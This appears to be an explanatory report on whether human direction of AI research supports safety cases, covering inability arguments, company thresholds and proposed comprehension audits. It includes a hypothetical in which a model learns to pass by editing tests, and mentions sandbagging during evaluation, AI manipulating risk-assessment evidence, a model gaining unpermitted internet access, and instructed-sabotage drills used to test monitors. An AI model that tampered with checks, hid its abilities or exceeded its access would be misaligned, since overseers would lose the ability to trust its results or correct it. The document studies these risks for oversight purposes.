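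Good presentation is a poor guide to good research. In a blinded review for *IdeaTaste*, experts compared AI proposals with human papers from 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. People who know the field less well can probably judge presentation more easily than the chance of success, so they may overrate AI proposals. The experts also gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. This makes it less likely that the benchmark was penalising good ideas that people had overlooked, although the experts were only predicting what would work.

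### Which results outsiders can judge

People can judge a result without having carried out the research when they have a test that a wrong result would fail, however the agent produced it. How much they can learn from such a test depends on the kind of result.

| Result | What an outsider can check | What someone still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs faster | Time it and compare its output with the old program's | Whether the comparison covers the cases that matter |
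| A computer has checked a proof | Read the statement and its definitions | Whether they express the original question |
| A model scores higher on a fixed test | Train it again and use fresh questions | How the score treats missing results, and whether the test measures the right thing |
| One training method beats another | Have a separate team repeat the comparison | How many runs each method got, and how carefully the agent tuned each one |
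| An approach doesn't work | Very little | What the agent tried, how well it tried it, and when it stopped |
| A cause explains an effect | Test a new prediction | Which other explanations the experiments ruled out |

The kinds of knowledge in the last column come from different places. An experienced researcher can often tell whether a test measures reasoning without opening the agent's files, because the answer depends on knowledge of the field. But experience can't tell a researcher how many runs the agent discarded in a particular experiment. If the agent leaves that number out, somebody has to look at the logs or use a program that does. The director can leave that to a colleague, as long as the colleague reports to her before she decides.

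Positive results tend to get more testing than negative ones. If an agent wrongly reports that a method works, people will build on it and may discover that it doesn't. But if the agent wrongly reports that a method fails, people will probably stop working on it and never discover the mistake. A mistaken report that a model shows no sign of deceiving its users can go unnoticed in the same way. To judge such a report, the person directing the research needs to know how hard the agents looked and whether their tests would have detected deception.

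## What human direction can prove in a safety argument

AI companies have to defend the claim that their research isn't heading out of human control. They do this with safety arguments, which set out the evidence that a system or project won't cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured documents of this kind before they continue any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial, error and reward. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

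The simplest kind of safety argument is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that the feared harm would require. Applied to AI that improves itself, it has three steps:

1. AI could improve itself out of control only if it could carry on AI research without people.
2. Current AI can't carry on AI research without people.
3. So current AI can't improve itself out of control.

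Anthropic made this kind of claim about Claude Opus 5, which it judged "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, also allows an early case against sabotage by AI to "rely heavily on capability limitations".

An inability argument doesn't depend on the AI's goals. A model that can't run a research programme can't run one secretly either, though a model that hid its abilities during testing could make the argument look sound when it wasn't. If research would stall soon after people stopped directing it, they could also halt it by withdrawing their direction.

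But the argument covers only harm that AI would do without people. An AI that can't continue alone could still do harm if people keep supplying goals, computing time and approvals. Companies are also trying to make the second step false. Fortune reports that OpenAI says it has built its "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction". By March 2028, OpenAI wants an automated researcher that could set its own research questions.

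### What "people still lead the research" can mean

A company that says people still lead its research could be making any of three claims:

- AI can't choose good research directions.
- People in fact choose the directions.
- People would notice a harmful course and stop it.

Suppose a researcher decides that the next model should be better at long programming tasks. An agent builds the training exercises and rewards the model whenever its code passes the tests. In 3% of the exercises, the model can also pass by editing the tests. The agent's summary gives only the average pass rate, so nobody finds out. The new model learns to tamper with checks, gets a higher score and becomes the team's coding agent. Its next job is to build the training exercises for its successor.

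The researcher chose the goal, and perhaps no AI could have chosen a better one. The research still took a harmful course because nobody noticed the loophole. An agent can leave a loophole in a training exercise without the judgement needed to pick a problem that deserves a year's work, so an AI's poor research taste is little protection against this kind of harm.

Most of the evidence on who leads AI research is about how well people and models choose, and which of them makes the choices. In *TASTE*, the best model predicted researchers' preferences less accurately than other researchers did, which is some evidence that models choose worse than people. OpenAI's account of who sets its priorities is evidence that people make the choices. Neither shows how often people would catch a loophole like the one in the training exercises.

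Choosing the goal probably helps a person notice trouble a little. Someone who asked for a model that writes better code has some idea of what the result should look like, and may be suspicious if the score jumps. But suppose that when a course of research is harmful, a sign of trouble reaches her in 80% of cases, she recognises it in half of those, and she then stops the work 90% of the time. She would stop 36% of harmful courses (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). Choosing all of her team's projects instead of most of them would not necessarily change any of those three numbers.

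There is some public evidence that companies will stop work when something goes wrong. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. But that access was a definite event that broke a rule, and a loophole that makes each model slightly more likely to cheat may never produce one.

If a company's staff understood the work and had tested their ability to spot sabotage, the company could also let AI choose many of its directions and still have good grounds for saying that people would notice and stop a harmful one. That ability matters more for safety than who chose the direction.

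### How fast research can go under human direction

People can keep choosing every goal while research becomes much faster. Suppose a researcher spends two working days choosing a project's question and judging the result, and 18 days on implementation. If agents do the implementation in one day, the project takes three days instead of 20. That is almost seven times as fast, and people still do all the directing.

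Seven times as many projects wouldn't make models improve seven times as fast, because experiments compete for computing power and the best ideas may run out. But nothing in the inability argument rules out rapid progress. An AI that plays no part in choosing research questions could still help produce several years of progress in one year, leaving people much less time to find mistakes or prepare for what the next model can do.

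METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before being able to automate all of it.

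Anthropic had based its conclusion partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

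When the inability argument relies on a survey like this, it also depends on how well staff know the agents' work. Staff who have stopped reading that work are less able to judge what the agents can't do.

### The companies' thresholds

Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that name the level of research ability at which they would need stronger safeguards. The table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company still applied the framework's thresholds in September to judge a new model's cybersecurity abilities.

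| | Anthropic | OpenAI (its "Critical" level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could replace researchers | All of the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A research agent with superhuman ability | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |
| AI progress speeds up | To twice the earlier pace | To five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Substantially, compared with the past |
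| What people must understand | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

In all three frameworks, either replacement or acceleration is enough to cross a threshold, so the companies recognise that research could become dangerously fast while people are still involved. If progress grew as fast as the number of projects, the team that works almost seven times as fast would cross both Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed thresholds, even with people choosing every goal.

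Anthropic's speed condition, which it calls "dramatic acceleration", requires the pace of AI progress to double. The baseline is the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling it means making two years of progress in one, so if models used to improve ninefold a year by some measure, they would now have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9). Researchers could produce twice as much without coming close to that, so Anthropic can report large gains in output and still say that it hasn't met the condition.

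The online post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's red line is too vague and would trigger a response too late. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months of research would bring almost three years of progress, and OpenAI might not act until that pace had lasted several months. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or say how many months count as "several", and that no outside evaluator took part in the self-improvement tests for GPT-5.5. It suggests that OpenAI halt once a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, and that an independent body measure this. That threshold would be easier to check, but like OpenAI's, it measures only what the AI can do.

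No threshold in the table measures how well people understand the research. A company whose staff could explain every experiment would reach the thresholds at the same point as one whose staff could explain none. Bodkin and colleagues looked for a published framework at any leading AI company that requires staff to show they understand what they are building before development can continue, and found none.

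Human oversight is part of some of the safeguards. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. It also lists code review among the measures that could support a case against sabotage. And it warns that once models cross the research threshold, AI may do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, so companies should consider whether AI has manipulated key evidence. That would be hard to investigate if only AI could follow the evidence.

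### Why red lines are hard to draw

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

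The interviewees also doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line, a limit that AI research must not cross. Bodkin and colleagues quote one of them: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. For example, a company could easily check a promise to stop when AI writes 90% of its code. But Anthropic's leaders have already estimated a share that high, and the company doesn't think its research is moving even twice as fast. A promise to stop when AI research starts to accelerate out of control would address the danger directly, but people would argue about whether that had happened.

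Anthropic's experience with its own threshold suggests that the interviewee was right. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that concluding a model had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research ability required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In August, according to SiliconANGLE, it reported that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

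Another way to draw a line is to specify what people must do. In 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They wrote in a statement that AI should not have the power to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring people's assistance supports the inability argument, because AI can't carry on alone, and requiring their approval gives them a role in which they can refuse.

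As worded, though, the statement is easy to satisfy. A researcher who reads a one-page summary and types "go ahead" has given explicit approval, and if she also starts the training run, she has arguably given assistance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore argue that a company follows the statement meaningfully only if its people understand and answer for what AI writes. The statement doesn't mention understanding, but its signatories presumably wanted people to be able to refuse for a good reason.

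### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through "comprehension audits", oral examinations of the people responsible for a piece of research, similar to a doctoral thesis defence. Each audit covers one "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

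Suppose the contribution is a change that removes duplicates from the training data. The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who have spent weeks learning how its systems work. They might pick this change at random, because it is important or new, or because records suggest that nobody looked at it closely. They study the code, the results and the records of past decisions without telling the team. If they see good evidence that people understood the work, or little is at stake, they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why. They can't drop it if the change is part of a required random sample.

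The team then gets too little notice to learn what it should already have known. The meeting might last 90 minutes. The team can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. The auditors ask what the change does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They might ask what the script counts as a duplicate, then what happens to two news articles that quote the same speech. Anyone who worked out an answer only after the team accepted the change has to disclose that.

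The auditors expect the team to have a deep understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the team's process, good familiarity with the findings and their analysis, and only a limited understanding of the model's inner workings. For each important aspect, it is enough for one member to give an adequate answer.

The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A team gets a conditional pass if it doesn't understand some less important part, or if an expert has left and the team needs time to recover. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a limit of two months for that recovery when the expert's system is important. A team fails if it has one critical gap in its understanding or a general pattern of poor understanding.

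If the team fails, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on the change, including for internal use, until the team shows it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. A failure must not count against anyone in a performance review. Bodkin and colleagues hope this will keep people honest and stop the audit from making individuals scapegoats.

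They describe two fictional audits, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team describes its design well but fails on a follow-up question. In the other, a team has taken a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because it understands the shortcut and the work it postponed. Errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension, so a team could pass with a bad or even dangerous experiment if it could explain what it did.

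In a safety argument, a pass shows that somebody knew enough to have a fair chance of noticing trouble, but not that anyone was looking for it or would have stopped the work.

Regulators already examine people in other dangerous jobs, including nuclear plant operators. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these examinations concern machines whose principles are well understood, unlike those of AI models.

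### How many audits a company needs

The auditors can't examine everything, so they have to judge the company from a sample. Suppose a share f of all its contributions would fail an audit. A contribution picked at random then passes with probability 1 − f. If the auditors pick n contributions at random, the probability that every one passes is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

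1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the contributions would fail, a single audit has a 25% chance of finding a failure. The chance that nine audits all pass is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%, so nine audits have about a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. Eight audits fall just short of 90%, and 17 give a chance just over 99%. Rarer failures require more audits: if only 5% of contributions would fail, the auditors need 45 audits for a 90% chance and 90 for a 99% chance.

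These numbers hold only if the auditors recognise every failure they examine. Suppose they miss three failures in ten, because some people talk well about work they don't understand. A failure rate of 25% then looks like 17.5%, and the auditors would need 24 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The formula also applies only to the group the auditors sample from, so 17 audits of one careful team would reveal little about other teams.

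A clean record is weaker evidence than it might seem. If 17 randomly chosen contributions all pass, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of its contributions would fail. If it completes 1,000 contributions a quarter, there could be up to 160 that nobody adequately understands. If one of the 1,000 is dangerous, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it.

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits mainly to detect a general loss of understanding, and 17 audits a quarter might be enough for that. To catch a single dangerous project, auditors would have to deliberately choose what to examine, for example by always including changes to how the company trains its models or tests them for deception. They could do both if they reported the two groups separately. Otherwise, a high failure rate among the suspicious cases could make the whole company look worse than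 it is.

### Measures that don't need an examination

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated research and how this affects oversight. Three of them would show what people still do.

| Measure | What the company would record | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options, analysis or recommendation, and how people checked it | Whether people really choose the directions | Staff may play down AI's role |
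| Researchers' time | The share of working time that goes to reviewing AI output, writing code, designing experiments and so on | Whether people have time to notice problems | Time spent reviewing may not be time spent thinking |
| Defects that escape review | Who or what reviewed the work, how serious each defect was and when it surfaced | Whether people catch mistakes | Nobody counts the defects that nobody finds |

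The record of high-stakes decisions would test a company's claim that people make the choices. Whenever someone approved a large training run, for example, they would answer a few questions, including whether they had adopted an AI's recommendation largely unchanged. If the answer was yes for nine approvals in ten, people would still formally make the decisions, but the claim that they lead the research would be hard to take at face value. Chan and colleagues expect companies to consider these answers highly sensitive because they could reveal strategy. They suggest reporting the answers confidentially to governments, perhaps combined across the industry.

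To measure researchers' time, a company could use software that classifies what is on their screens. This would raise privacy concerns, and it would miss thinking done away from the screen, such as when a researcher works out what is wrong with an experiment on the walk home. A sharp fall in time spent on review would still be a useful warning. If researchers used to spend ten hours a week on review and now spend two, while agents produce eight times as much, each piece of work gets a fortieth of the review time it did before.

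Defects are closer to what matters for safety. Companies could randomly sample pull requests, analyses and training logs, and record how long each defect went unnoticed. This could show, for example, that people now take two months to catch serious defects they used to catch within a week, even if the number of defects hasn't changed. But this is hard for research findings, because experts can disagree about whether an analysis is defective and may discover the problem only years later.

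Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. For example, AI may play a bigger part in important decisions because it has become more reliable, but that explanation is less likely if defects in its work are also rising.

Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures has an obvious point at which a company should stop. An audit does, because a team that fails can't release its work. That is an advantage, but the company still has to decide how bad a gap must be to count as critical. The interviewee's complaint about red lines applies here too. A company could pass every audit while moving dangerously fast, or fail one because of a harmless dashboard.

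Another of Chan and colleagues' proposals would test more directly whether a company would notice if its research took a harmful course. The company would instruct an AI to sabotage experiments, hide faults in code or manipulate test results in a sealed copy of its research systems, then count how often its oversight caught the attempt. As described, this mainly tests automated monitoring, but the company could also show its researchers some of the sabotaged results and see who questioned them. The test wouldn't show how likely an AI is to attempt sabotage without instructions, but it would measure how often people notice sabotage, which the company would otherwise have to guess.

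### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or around 1,000 hours. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings (22 audits × 4 people × 1.5 hours = 132 hours), plus the time needed to give the auditors access.

A company that weighs only the 150 hours against the benefit leaves out most of the burden of an audit programme. To pass, people would have to study work that they now accept after reading a summary. The ten researchers with 320 changes a week didn't have time even to review everything their agents produced, so a serious audit programme would push them to accept less. Bodkin and colleagues would probably count that as a success, since they want audits to counteract the pressure to automate more.

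A team might also cram for the audit. Agents can explain code quickly, and a clever researcher could learn a lot about a change in two evenings. Auditors can counter this by giving short notice, asking unexpected follow-up questions, and checking records of what people knew when they accepted the work. If people start studying every contribution before they accept it, in case of an audit, the audit has had its intended effect. A team that accepts everything unread and studies only after it gets notice is harder to catch. Auditors would need good records from before the notice, and a team that works mostly through agents may keep few records of its own thinking.

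The auditors' independence is a more serious problem. Only a few companies do leading AI research, so an auditor who fails one of them could lose a large share of her income, or her access. Bodkin and colleagues would like governments to require audits by accredited auditors whom the company can't choose. These audits would need access similar to that of employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access to outside evaluators, but neither has promised to let evaluators test what staff understand.

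Competition makes voluntary audits fragile. If one company pauses a release for three weeks because a team failed its audit, a rival that runs no audits gains three weeks. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The same reasoning would apply to audits. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also compete to look safe, and that losing track of one's own research is bad for business. Both points are probably true, but a company under pressure could keep the audits and quietly make the questions easier. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a common standard with outside enforcement would be the best protection.

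Bodkin and colleagues argue that people should remain responsible for the research until someone has made a strong safety case for doing without them. This gives people a reason to keep understanding the work even if AI reviewers are better at finding mistakes, and it sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who would remove people. But it doesn't show that a researcher improves safety more by spending an hour studying an experiment than by spending it improving the automated checks. Which is the better use of her time may well vary from one contribution to the next.

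No one has shown that the audits work, either. Bodkin and colleagues report no pilot, but they call for one at a leading company that would have no power to block releases. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and the pilot would meet its target for auditor agreement if they agreed at least 90% of the time. But two auditors can agree and both be wrong. If almost every team passed, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were too lenient.

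A company could address this by including cases where it knows the answer. It might ask some volunteers to study what their agents produced before accepting it, and others to accept similar work after reading only the summary. Auditors who didn't know who was in which group would examine both. If they passed most of the people who had read only the summary, a pass should be treated as weak evidence in a safety argument.
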